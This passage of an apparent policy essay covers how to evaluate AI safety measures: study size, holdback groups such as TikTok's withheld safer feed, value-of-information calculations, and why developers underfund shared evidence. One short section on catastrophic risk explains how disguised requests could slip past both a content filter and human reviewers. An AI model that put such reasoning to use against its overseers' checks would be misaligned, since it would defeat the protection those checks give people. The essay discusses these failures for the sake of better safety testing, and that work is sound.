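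The Safety Nudges study was far too small by this standard. Elangovan and colleagues had about 1,000 warnings in each week, but would have needed about 3,100 to confirm a rise from 8.7% to 10.8% in how often users questioned an answer. Even 3,100 would have been too few, because the formula assumes that the warnings are independent, and the same 45 people produced all of them.

Even very large trials can miss a modest improvement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Confirming a reduction of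 that size would take nearly 590,000 women per group. The trial did achieve its main aim of checking that AI support was not clearly worse. It could enrol so many women partly because they were coming in for screening anyway.

Conversely, a very large study can detect changes too small to matter. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could detect a fall from 10 to 9.9 events per 10,000 and correctly call it statistically significant, though hardly anyone would be safer. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, repeatedly encountered confusion between statistical significance and practical importance when it worked with developers of medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends setting thresholds by what matters to patients as well as by what statistics can detect.

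### Updates, switched accounts and attackers

Chatbots change during studies. A randomised study can still compare the groups fairly if both get each update at the same time, but its result is an average over several versions. Researchers should record which version was used in every conversation so that they can check whether the effect changed. Foote and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 partway through their study and sensibly adjusted for the model in their analysis, although fewer participants used each model as a result. It would also help to name in advance the changes that require a fresh review, and some medical device makers already file such plans for their software.

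People also change how they use a system over time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that users keep adapting their prompts and expectations as they get to know a model. The MHRA warns that people who check an AI system's output tend to look less carefully once it has proved reliable. Parents might read the first alert closely and ignore the tenth, and a two-week study would record only their early attention.

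Users who switch accounts make a measure look weaker than it is. Suppose alerts cut a harm by 20%, from 10 to 8 events per 10,000 users, but a fifth of the teenagers assigned to receive them move to an account without alerts. The average rate in their group then falls only to 8.4, and the study needs about 564,000 users per group instead of 353,000. Researchers should still count all teenagers in the group they were randomly assigned to. Those who switch may be at highest risk, so dropping them from the analysis could make the group look healthier than it was. Including them also gives a more useful result, because teenagers will switch accounts after the study too.

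Attackers can make a measure look more effective than it is by switching to accounts that don't have it. Suppose fraudsters commit 100 frauds a month through each of two equal groups of accounts. The developer adds a new filter to one group, and half of the frauds there move to the other. The counts are now 50 and 150, so the filter appears to have cut fraud by two-thirds, although the total is still 200. A study of deliberate misuse therefore has to measure the total as well as the difference between the groups. Introducing the filter to whole regions at different times makes switching harder, though a fraudster can fake a location. The study should also report results for each month and run long enough for attackers to find a way around the filter, since a strong first month may only mean that they haven't found one yet.

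### Harms that have never happened

If none of the n people in a study suffers a particular harm, its true rate might still be above zero, but the rule of three lets researchers be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in n. If each person has a probability p of suffering the harm, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so at any higher rate the researchers would very probably have seen at least one case.

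If 30,000 people use a chatbot with a new filter and none of them comes to serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 90,000 people among 900 million users. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, a study would have to follow about 3 million people without a single case. This calculation also assumes that future users will resemble the ones in the study, and it provides little reassurance about an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works.

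The rule is almost useless for catastrophes, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. If three years pass without one, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one a year. Nobody could or should run a study that waits for a catastrophe to happen.

Researchers can still study the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. They can count how often people try to get dangerous instructions, hire experts to attack the filters, and send staged attacks through the live system without telling the team that monitors it. Each of these tests can show that a measure has failed, but the results are much harder to combine into a reliable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and human reviewers miss 10% of those they see. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets past both, 0.1%, only if reviewers catch the requests that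 fooled the filter as often as they catch others. A request disguised well enough to fool the filter may fool the reviewers too, so the true share could be close to 1%.

### Withholding a protective measure

The strongest design is also the hardest to defend in public, because it leaves some people without a protection that others have. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful videos, but it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less addictive, according to a confidential company document described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old in the holdback group, was shown a stream of videos about suicide and self-harm. He died by suicide in February 2022. One case can't show whether the safer feed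 would have saved him.

Two US senators accused TikTok of knowingly withholding a critical safety measure (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*), and New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. TikTok confirmed that it runs such tests but denied that they make the platform less safe for participants (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave young users "placebo" safety tools (The News International, 2026, *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments*). If this is true, it is worse than withholding a tool, because a teenager who thinks a protection is on has no reason to look for another.

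Holdback groups are useful because a company may be wrong to believe that a measure protects people. New York and California, for example, have passed laws requiring some chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, warns in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that such a reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone. If she is right, a holdback group would be spared that harm. The objection to holdback groups is that a company which believes a measure protects people should give it to everyone, especially children, who can't meaningfully agree to go without it. But a company that spends six months perfecting a measure also withholds it from everyone in the meantime, and that delay rarely causes outrage and doesn't show whether the measure works.

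Medical researchers usually require genuine uncertainty among experts about whether a treatment helps before they randomise patients. By that standard, it would be hard to justify leaving some users without a filter that blocks child abuse images, but parental alerts seem a reasonable candidate for randomisation, since they might help some teenagers and endanger others. The choice of outcome also matters. TikTok's groups were large enough to detect a 20% fall in a harm that affects about 1.5 people in 100,000, but the company measured how much people used the app. The study may have put people at risk without finding out whether the safer feed protected anyone.

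Researchers can also reduce the number of people who go without the measure. If nine users get it for every one who doesn't, a study of the fall from 10 to 8 events per 10,000 needs about 213,000 people in the holdback group instead of 353,000. The other group, however, needs 1.9 million. An independent committee can watch the results and end the study early if one group is clearly doing worse. Asking for consent is fairer still, but it changes who takes part. When Foote and colleagues asked for consent before assigning people to groups, only 12% of those invited joined.

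A developer can also give everyone some protection and compare two versions of it. Half of the parents might get a plain alert, for example, and the other half an alert with advice on what to say to their child. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) calls this a policy effect, the average difference in outcome between deploying one system and deploying another. The developer can repeat the test whenever it improves the measure. But the difference between two versions is smaller than the difference between an alert and no alert, so the studies have to be bigger. If the plain alert cuts a harm from 10 to 9 per 10,000 and the better one cuts it to 8, telling them apart takes about 1.3 million users per group. And if both versions do equally well, the study can't show whether either is better than no alert. To find out, a developer could run one short holdback study when it first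 introduces alerts and compare versions after that.

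## Deciding whether a study is worth its cost and whether use may continue meanwhile

Even a short holdback study costs money, and some users go without the measure while it runs. Whether the study is worthwhile depends on what the developer will do with the result. If the developer would keep its parental alerts whatever the study found, for example, even a well-run study can't improve that decision. If a bad result would lead the developer to drop the alerts, economists can estimate the study's value in advance.

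The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a study's result instead of without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in 1961, and health economists later adapted it to medical treatments. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health system should choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit after costs, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. Uncertainty then matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research.

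*Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access* (Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with an existing treatment, A, and a new one, B. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in full health. Of four equally likely possibilities, B gives patients 5 units more than A in one and 1 unit less in the other three. B is better by half a unit on average, so the health system should choose it, although the odds are three to one that A is better. Learning the truth before choosing would gain another 0.75 units on average, which is more than the half unit gained by choosing B without that information.

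### The formulas

The formulas all use net benefit, which is the value of what an option achieves minus what it costs. NB(d, θ) is the net benefit of option d when the unknown facts are θ. E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by probability, and max means the value of the best available option.

The expected value of perfect information is what a decision maker would gain, on average, by learning the truth before choosing:

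EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of making the best choice now. No study can be worth more than the difference between them, so a funder can rule out any study that costs more.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study, whose result X nobody knows yet:

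EVSI = E{max E[NB(d, θ) | X]} − max E[NB(d, θ)]

To calculate it, an analyst works out the best option for each result the study might produce, then averages across the results, weighting each by its likelihood.

The expected net benefit of sampling then subtracts the cost of the study:

ENBS = EVSI × T − C

Here EVSI is the gain per year across all users, T is the number of years the result will guide the decision, and C is the full cost of the study, including anything participants lose by taking part. According to *Value of Information* (2017), researchers typically look for the sample size that maximizes the study's net value. A bigger study is more reliable, but at some point the extra reliability is worth less than the cost of adding more users.

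### A worked example

Suppose a scam filter costs a developer $20 million a year and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents $50 million of fraud a year, and otherwise it prevents none. The expected benefit is therefore $25 million a year, which is $5 million more than the filter costs, so without a study the developer should keep it.

With perfect information, the developer would keep the filter only if it worked. That would be worth $30 million half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of $15 million a year. This is $10 million more than the average of $5 million without perfect information.

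Suppose a study has 80% power and a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there, and that the developer acts on the result.

| What happens | Chance | The developer's choice | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter works and the study detects it | 40% | Keep | $30 million |
| The filter works but the study misses it | 10% | Drop | $0 |
| The filter is useless and the study finds no effect | 47.5% | Drop | $0 |
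| The filter is useless but the study finds an effect | 2.5% | Keep | −$20 million |

The average is $12 million minus $0.5 million, or $11.5 million a year. This is $6.5 million more than the developer would get by keeping the filter without a study.

If the study takes a year and its result guides decisions for the next four, the gain is $26 million. The study costs $3 million. While it runs, half of the users go without a filter worth $5 million a year on average, at a loss of another $2.5 million. The net benefit is $20.5 million.

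If the chance that the filter works is 30%, keeping it loses $5 million a year on average, so without a study the developer should withhold it. With the study, the average gain is $6.5 million a year, because the filter works and passes often enough to outweigh the occasional false positive. The $2.5 million loss now comes from giving half of the users a filter that probably isn't worth its cost. The net benefit is again $20.5 million, but here the study could lead the developer to keep a filter it would otherwise withhold, rather than drop one it would otherwise keep.

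A large developer could avoid most of the $2.5 million. In the earlier example of a harm that falls from 10 to 8 per 10,000 users, a study needed 353,000 people in each group. If the developer has 100 million users and withholds the safety measure from only 353,000 of them, the expected loss is less than $20,000.

The $26 million is less certain because it assumes the result stays valid for four years, which is a long time for an AI system. The study and the lost protection cost $5.5 million, and the result is worth $6.5 million a year, so it has to stay valid for about ten months to cover those costs. A developer that plans to replace the underlying model sooner should probably wait and study the new version, unless there is good reason to think the result will carry over.

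The example also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns. Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, points out that standard calculations make the same assumption about doctors, who are often slow to change treatments. Heath instead estimates how many patients would get each treatment after each possible result, with stronger evidence usually changing practice more. In the filter example at 50%, the whole gain comes from dropping the filter after a bad result. If there is only an even chance that the developer would drop it, the net benefit falls from $20.5 million to $7.5 million. Below about a 21% chance, the study isn't worth running.

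All of these figures include benefits to everyone, but most of the benefit of preventing fraud goes to users and banks. A developer that counts only its own benefit may therefore decide against a study that is well worth doing.

### Approve, study or reject

Deciding whether a study is worth its cost is closely tied to deciding whether people may use the product meanwhile. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) sets out a framework to help NICE make both decisions together. Walker and colleagues, who had an unrestricted grant from the drug company Pfizer, developed a similar one for health payers in general. The two frameworks share four basic decisions, which can apply to an AI safety measure or to the product it protects.

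| Decision | For a safety measure, such as parental alerts | For the product, such as a chatbot for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Every linked parent gets alerts | Any teenager may use it |
| Approve with research | Most parents get alerts while a study follows a holdback group | Any teenager may use it while researchers study its effects |
| Only in research | Only families in a trial get alerts | Only teenagers in a trial may use it |
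| Reject | Nobody gets alerts | Nobody under 18 may use it |

*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) bases approval on seven judgements, and only the first is whether the technology is probably worth its cost. The others are whether approval commits money that can't be recovered, whether more research seems worthwhile, whether the research could still happen after approval, whether some of the uncertainty will resolve with time alone, whether the research is worth its cost, and whether approving now gains more than it gives up.

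The next table shows how the best decision about the scam filter changes. It gives the expected value of each decision over five years, in millions of dollars. The values are calculated for a study that takes the first year and involves only a small share of users. During that year, nearly all users have the filter under "approve with research", and almost none have it under "only in research".

| Situation | Approve | Approve with research | Only in research | Reject |
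|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that the filter works | **125** | 122 | 97 | 0 |
| 50% chance | 25 | **48** | 43 | 0 |
| 50% chance, and full release needs $12 million of equipment | 13 | 36 | **38** | 0 |
| 30% chance | −25 | 18 | **23** | 0 |
| 5% chance | −87.5 | −19.5 | −2 | **0** |

At 90%, the developer should keep the filter even after a bad result, because that result would more likely mean that the study missed a real effect than that the filter doesn't work. The $3 million spent on the study would therefore be wasted. At 5%, the filter is so unlikely to work that testing it costs more than it is likely to gain. The study is worth running in the three rows between, where the best decision depends on what happens during the year it takes.

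### Whether the study can still happen after release

In medicine, approval often prevents the research that would have shown whether it was right. Patients who can already get a drug have little reason to join a trial where they might not get it, and doctors may consider such a trial unethical. Walker and colleagues conclude that a payer should sometimes withhold a treatment that is probably good, if future patients would lose more from the missing evidence than current patients would gain from early access. In the second row of the table, a developer that can't do the study after release must choose between $25 million and $43 million, so it should test the filter first.

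AI developers can release alerts to nearly everyone and still keep a holdback group, which a health service can rarely do with a drug. But they have to plan this before the release, because taking a protection away from people who already have it is harder to defend than introducing it gradually. A holdback group may also be illegal if a law requires the measure for every user, as some laws do with reminders that a chatbot isn't human. A legislature that wants to know whether its rule works could phase it in by region or exempt approved studies.

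Studying the product is harder because, if most teenagers already use a chatbot, researchers will struggle to find a comparable group who don't. They could pay volunteers to stop for a few months, but those who agree may be the least attached to it. The developer could offer a new feature, such as a voice companion, to a random group of consenting families before anyone else.

Occasionally, researchers can get the evidence they need only after release. Claxton and colleagues say that studying rare side effects, or linking a surrogate to long-term outcomes, may require a treatment to be in wide use. They would approve a treatment that probably isn't worth its cost if approval is the only way to get the evidence and the evidence is worth more than the expected loss. The same could apply to a safety measure against a rare harm, since a study of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users needed about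 70 million people. But this is a poor argument for releasing a dangerous product, because it would hurt the people being studied.

### Costs that nobody can recover

In the third row of the table, releasing the filter to everyone requires buying $12 million of equipment. Releasing it immediately gains $5 million during the year of the study, but there is a 57.5% chance that the study finds no effect and the equipment is wasted, an expected loss of $6.9 million. The developer therefore does slightly better by testing the filter on a small scale first, if it can do so without buying the equipment.

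It can make sense to wait before adopting a treatment even if nobody is studying it. Walker and colleagues describe a treatment that will either add 1 unit of health a year or remove half a unit, depending on something that will be known in a year, such as a future drug price. Adopting it requires an investment that takes 2 units of health from other patients. Over ten years, adopting it now produces an average net gain of 0.5 units, while waiting a year and adopting it only if it turns out to be beneficial produces 3.5. A developer that is about to replace its model faces much the same choice about an expensive filter built for the old one.

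Many of the irreversible losses in AI involve something other than money. An age check may require people to upload identity documents, and if those leak, cancelling the check won't make them private again. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take back the copies others have downloaded. People also get attached to products. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

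Deaths and injuries are irreversible too, and they can count for or against waiting. Claxton and colleagues warn that some patients may not survive long enough to benefit from research that delays their treatment. Similarly, if teenagers are already using a chatbot, delaying a promising safety measure may expose them to irreversible harm. Delaying a chatbot that hasn't been released avoids that harm, but also forgoes whatever good the chatbot would have done. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to move faster on safety measures than on new products. For example, a developer could give a new alert to everyone except a small holdback group, while restricting a risky new feature to a trial.

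The two decisions can also depend on each other. Suppose fraudsters use a feature to steal $50 million a year, and the feature is worth $30 million a year to honest users. A filter would cost $20 million a year and has a 50% chance of stopping all the fraud. On average, offering the feature loses $15 million a year with the filter and $20 million without it, so the developer should withdraw the feature. But if the filter works, the feature and filter together are worth $10 million a year. Testing them in a small trial for a year, and reopening the feature only if the filter passes, is worth about $9 million over five years. If the feature were worth $200 million a year, the developer should keep it available whether or not the filter worked, and would use the study only to decide whether to keep the filter.

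### Whether anyone can change the decision

Research has no value to someone who can't change their decision. Walker and colleagues sort payers by whether they can delay or reconsider a decision, influence the price and make sure research happens. A payer that can't reconsider should go by its best current estimate. A payer that can reconsider but can't make anyone do the research should be wary of approving with research, since the research may not happen, leaving the payer with an ordinary approval. Walker and colleagues place NICE roughly in this group.

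In the second row of the filter table, approving with research is the best decision, at $48 million. If the developer never does the study, its value falls to $25 million, the same as plain approval, and "only in research" becomes the best option at $43 million. A regulator that doubts it could withdraw permission later therefore has a good reason to ask for the evidence first. Claxton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about drugs when manufacturers can't be trusted to finish a study and public funders won't pay for one.

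Health payers can also negotiate the price. A lower price makes early access more attractive and mistakes less costly, so it can change the decision from "only in research" to "approve". This won't help much with a chatbot that is already free. Claxton and colleagues note that even a free treatment may deserve rejection if it could do serious harm. For AI, the closest equivalent to a price cut would be a less risky version of the product, perhaps with shorter sessions or no memory of past chats. A regulator might approve that version while the full version stays in a trial.

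### Invented probabilities

The 50% in the filter example is invented. Real estimates may not be much better, because they would often rest on pre-release tests, which predict real use poorly.

The decision often doesn't depend on the exact probability. If half of the users go without the filter, the study is worth running at any probability from about 14% to 66%. If the study needs only a small share of users, the range widens to about 7% to 73%. Two experts who put the chance at 20% and 60% would disagree about whether to release the filter but agree on testing it.

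A developer that doesn't estimate a safety measure's chance of working still makes a judgement about it. If it keeps a $20 million filter to prevent $50 million of fraud, it is acting as if the filter has at least a 40% chance of success. Writing that figure down lets other people challenge it.

Analysts can also collect experts' estimates systematically. Claxton and colleagues tested their framework on a treatment for chronic angina in which inflatable cuffs squeeze the patient's legs to improve blood flow. A trial had shown a better quality of life after 12 months, but nobody knew how long the benefit would last. Through a formal process, clinical experts estimated the chance that patients would keep benefiting in later years and stated how uncertain they were. The same process could work for AI safety measures, especially if the organisers kept the estimates and compared them with the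 results.

The estimates shouldn't come from the developer alone. In the filter example, a company could avoid a study just by saying it was 80% confident. At that level, even a bad result wouldn't justify dropping the filter, so the formula would make the study look worthless.

The method is also not yet in routine use among health research funders, despite two decades of progress, according to *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*. In AI, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, and calls for research on how to weigh this against the burden of running the evaluation. NICE itself uses a simpler test for some promising devices and digital tools. Under a scheme it began piloting in 2022, described in *Early health technology assessment*, committees ask only whether the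 benefits plausibly outweigh the harms, and attach a plan for collecting the missing evidence. An AI regulator could start with a test this simple and save the full calculation for expensive studies.

### Harms without a price

The formulas don't require benefits to be measured in dollars, so they can be applied to a teenager's self-harm as well as to fraud losses. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that the definition of benefit depends on the problem. A health service can use years of healthy life if it also estimates how much health the same money would produce elsewhere. Walker and colleagues assume in their examples that every £20,000 of extra spending deprives other patients of one year of healthy life.

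Researchers have applied the method outside health. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compared programmes for young offenders and valued each crime-free year at €71,700. At that value, knowing for certain which programme was best would be worth €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who were eligible. These figures are upper limits on what research could be worth, and they depend heavily on the value assigned to a crime-free year.

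If people can't agree on the dollar value of preventing a death, an analyst can instead calculate how high it must be for a safety measure to be worth its cost. Suppose parental alerts cost $20 million a year and have a 50% chance of preventing ten deaths a year. That is an average of five deaths prevented a year, so the alerts are worth keeping if preventing a death is worth more than $4 million. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million when it assesses road safety rules, so by that standard the developer should keep the alerts.

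Adding all the benefits and harms together can still hide who gains and who loses. If an alert system protects many teenagers but gets a few beaten by a violent parent, the total may be positive, but the system may be unacceptable until the developer fixes that problem. It would be better to report such harms separately and set a limit on them in advance than to convert them into dollars.

### Catastrophic risks

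The method works least well for catastrophes. Suppose that a pandemic started with an AI system's help would cost $10 trillion, and that a $20 million safety measure would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the measure is worth $500 million a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the measure is worth $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without such a pandemic to rule out a chance of 1 in 10,000, so the result mostly reflects the beliefs of whoever chose the probability.

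Averages can also be misleading for a risk of this kind. A health service makes hundreds of decisions about treatments, so it can recover from some bad ones and its gains and losses tend to even out. Global catastrophes don't happen often enough for losses to even out in this way. It may be reasonable to pay more than the expected loss to avoid one, but the standard formulas don't include that preference unless an analyst adds it.

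Higher stakes don't necessarily make a study more valuable, either. If the filter in the worked example would prevent $200 million of harm a year instead of $50 million, the developer should keep it even after a bad result. There would still be a 17% chance that the filter worked and the study had missed it, and 17% of $200 million is more than the filter costs. The study therefore couldn't change the decision to keep the filter. A more powerful study might change it, as might one that compared the filter with a better version.

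Even when nobody can estimate the overall risk, researchers can study parts of it. *Value of Information* defines the expected value of partial perfect information as the gain from learning one unknown exactly. A study of that unknown alone can't be worth more than this. For a filter against biological weapons, the unknown might be how often skilled attackers get past it. If they nearly always succeed, the developer should replace the filter or restrict the model, whether the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 or somewhat lower.

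Reversibility is also easier to judge than the probability of harm. A developer that first gives a powerful model to a small group of vetted users can still withdraw it if tests of its filters go badly, but it can't withdraw published weights. Waiting forgoes the good the model would have done in the meantime, and that loss is usually easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe. But a trial with vetted users would reveal little about how criminals would use the model, so the developer would also need experts to attack its filters before a wider release.

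## Why developers underpay for evidence that all can use

The developer in the scam filter example would pay the whole cost of a study but get only part of the benefit. Rival developers would get some of the rest, because they could use the results to improve their own filters without paying for the study.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published evidence fits this definition well. If a study found that most parents ignore alerts about their teenagers, every developer that sends such alerts could use the finding. Benefiting from the study without helping to pay for it is called free riding.

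*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this problem for tests of AI capability. Someone acting for society would keep spending on better tests until another dollar added only a dollar of value. A private producer that captures a fraction α of the value stops earlier, when another dollar adds only a dollar to its own share. If α is 0.2, it stops when another dollar would still add five dollars of value.

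A developer can prevent free riding by keeping its results secret, but then its rivals have to repeat the study or go without the evidence. *Outcome-based reimbursement in Central-Eastern Europe and Middle-East* describes the same waste in health care, where payers duplicate one another's work if the data from outcome-based reimbursement schemes stay unpublished.

### A game with five developers

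Suppose five developers send similar parental alerts. A $3 million study would show which kind of alert works, and each developer would gain $1 million from knowing. Together they would gain $5 million, so the study is worth running. The results would be public, and the developers that agreed to pay would split the cost equally.

| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each developer that waits |
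|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $0 |
| 1 | $3 million | −$2 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| 4 | $0.75 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | – |

Whatever the others do, each developer does better by waiting. If nobody else pays, it loses $2 million by paying and nothing by waiting. If all the others pay, it gains $0.4 million by paying and $1 million by waiting. So all five wait, nobody runs the study, and each gains nothing, when each would have gained $0.4 million if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

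A binding contract can change the outcome. Suppose each developer promises to pay $600,000 on condition that the other four do too. If any developer refuses, there is no study, so each should sign. But this works only if every signature is necessary. If the study can go ahead with four, each developer will try to be the one that doesn't pay, because it would gain $1 million while the others gain $250,000 each.

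Developers that need a new study every year could also take turns paying for it. Over five years, each would pay $3 million once and gain $5 million. But the developer whose turn comes last will already have received four free studies, so it will pay only if it expects the rotation to continue.

If the study cost less than $1 million, any of the five developers would gain by paying for it alone. Large trials can be surprisingly cheap. RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, cost £20 million, but *Large simple randomized controlled trials* puts the cost at less than £40 per patient for each question answered, partly because the researchers used data from existing systems. With an outside grant of $2.5 million, a developer could pay the remaining $500,000 and still gain. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from waiting for others to pay.

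The game leaves out the benefits to users. If the study cost $6 million and would save users $50 million, the five developers still wouldn't pay for it, even with a perfect contract, because it is worth only $5 million to them combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many victims aren't customers. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, the harm to the person depicted never appears in the developer's accounts.

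### Treatments that nobody had a reason to test

The drug company Genentech had little reason to test whether one of its drugs worked as well as a much more expensive one. Ranibizumab treats wet macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy an older person's central vision. It cost about $2,000 per injection, while a closely related drug, bevacizumab, cost about $50 (*Wet age related macular degeneration management and follow-up*). Genentech makes both, as *Cost-effectiveness of Anti-VEGF treatments for age-related macular degeneration* notes, but had approval to sell only ranibizumab for use in the eye. Doctors used bevacizumab anyway, and it was the most common drug of its type for the disease in the United States, although no large trial had compared the two (*Antivascular Endothelial Growth Factor Agents for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*).

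Genentech sells both ranibizumab and a cheaper drug, bevacizumab. If a trial showed that bevacizumab worked just as well, each patient who switched from monthly injections of ranibizumab would spend $23,400 less a year on Genentech's drugs. Genentech didn't fund the trial, but the National Eye Institute, a US public agency, did. *Individualized Treatment of Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports that the researchers randomised 1,208 patients. After a year of monthly injections, patients could read 8.0 more letters on an eye chart with bevacizumab and 8.5 more with ranibizumab, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adverse events elsewhere in the body were 1.29 times as common with bevacizumab, though most were of kinds that doctors don't usually associate with these drugs. Doctors who had been prescribing bevacizumab for years would have wanted to know both results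 much sooner.

Many cheap treatments never find such a funder. A company that proves an old, unpatented drug works for another disease can't stop other manufacturers from selling the same pill. *Exploring new uses for existing drugs* calls these medicines "financial orphans". Medicare asked for a study of oxygen for cluster headaches, but nobody can patent oxygen, and the study never took place. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* reports that investment in trials of existing drugs that might treat the disease follows patents at least as closely as it follows the quality of the evidence.

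*Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* found that manufacturers never added a new approved use for two-thirds of new drugs. Some of those drugs may have no other use. But when manufacturers did add one, it was mostly long before cheap copies arrived, which suggests that money also matters.

Medical devices are a closer match for AI safety measures, because rivals can copy them and manufacturers keep changing them. In *Incentivising research into the effectiveness of medical devices*, Drummond, Tarricone and Torbica (2016) explain that a company can often sell a device without running its own expensive study, by claiming that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. Drug companies get a period in which rivals can't rely on their trial data, but device companies often don't.

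Drummond and colleagues also cite an analysis of pacemakers and other implanted heart devices in the United States. Between 1979 and 2012, the regulator approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements for modified versions. The device's design changed in 37% of the modifications, and the regulator rarely asked for new clinical data. A company that had paid for a good study of the first version would soon have been selling a different one.

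Making every company run its own study would stop free riding, but Drummond and colleagues warn that it could waste money on unnecessary trials and help large companies shut out small ones. They prefer that companies share the cost according to their sales.

### Reasons not to know

A study's result can hurt the developer if other people can see it. The standard value-of-information formulas don't account for this. Leaving aside the study's cost, they never give a result a negative value, because the decision maker can always ignore it. But if a study finds that parental alerts prevent no harm, a bereaved family's lawyers could use it to argue that the company knew the alerts didn't work. A regulator could use it to justify restricting the chatbot, and a rival could mention it to customers. TikTok's test of a safer feed has already become part of a lawsuit against the company.

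These risks can stop developers from sharing a study even if they have solved the free-riding problem. Suppose each of the five developers thinks a bad result is 50% likely and would cost it $1 million in legal fees and lost customers. Each would then lose $100,000 on average by sharing the study, so none would sign the contract.

The people who deliver a treatment may have similar worries. *A trial on unruptured intracranial aneurysms (the TEAM trial)* describes a failed attempt to test a procedure for brain aneurysms that haven't burst. Obstacles included the fear that insurers in some countries would refuse to pay for the procedure and that doctors or hospitals might lose income. The researchers repeatedly asked industry for money and got none. Device makers didn't need the trial, since every device approved in the field over the previous three decades had reached the market on records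 of 100 or fewer patients, without a control group.

Rothery, Claxton and colleagues (2017) note in *Characterising uncertainty in the assessment of medical devices* that a manufacturer may still have an incentive to do research only if a payer has rejected its device and the manufacturer believes the device has unproven benefits. A developer whose alerts are already running and have earned it some good publicity has a similar reason not to test whether they work. But not testing them also carries legal risk, because a court may decide that a company with so much data should have known whether they worked.

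Independent checking seems to be rare even in published safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim. This was a small pilot in which one person judged the papers, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie treats adopting stricter standards as a coordination problem in which whoever moves first is at a disadvantage. A company that invites outside checks will probably have more failures on record than a rival that doesn't, even if its product is safer.

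### Reasons to pay anyway

Developers do spend a lot on some kinds of safety. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Chatbots that make things up are less useful to a bank, so a developer that fixed the problem would win customers. Competition should therefore lead developers to fund work on frequent failures that customers notice. It gives them much less reason to make rare catastrophes less likely, because customers may not see any difference.

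Business customers often can't judge an AI system's risks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers can check products for these customers, and that a developer can use its insurance to signal quality. If insurers set premiums according to each developer's risk, good evidence could also save developers money. But Trout says the available policies cover only small and medium accidents caused by products, so they create little demand for evidence about anything worse.

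Reputation is a weaker incentive than it appears. Customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about the quality of one product, so a careless company can benefit from the efforts of careful ones. For example, a developer that proved its alerts worked might lead parents to trust other developers' alerts too. But the first company to publish good evidence may attract customers before its rivals catch up. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* similarly argues that drug companies can profit from being first on the market even if others later rely on their data.

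How much a developer will pay for evidence also depends on how specific the finding is to its own software. If OpenAI learned that its software misses half of all crises in Spanish, it could fix the problem, but a rival with different software would learn little. If OpenAI learned that parents don't know what to say after an alert, every developer could use the finding. Developers therefore have more reason to study their own software than to study what happens after an alert arrives, which is closer to the harm.

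### A model of safety investment

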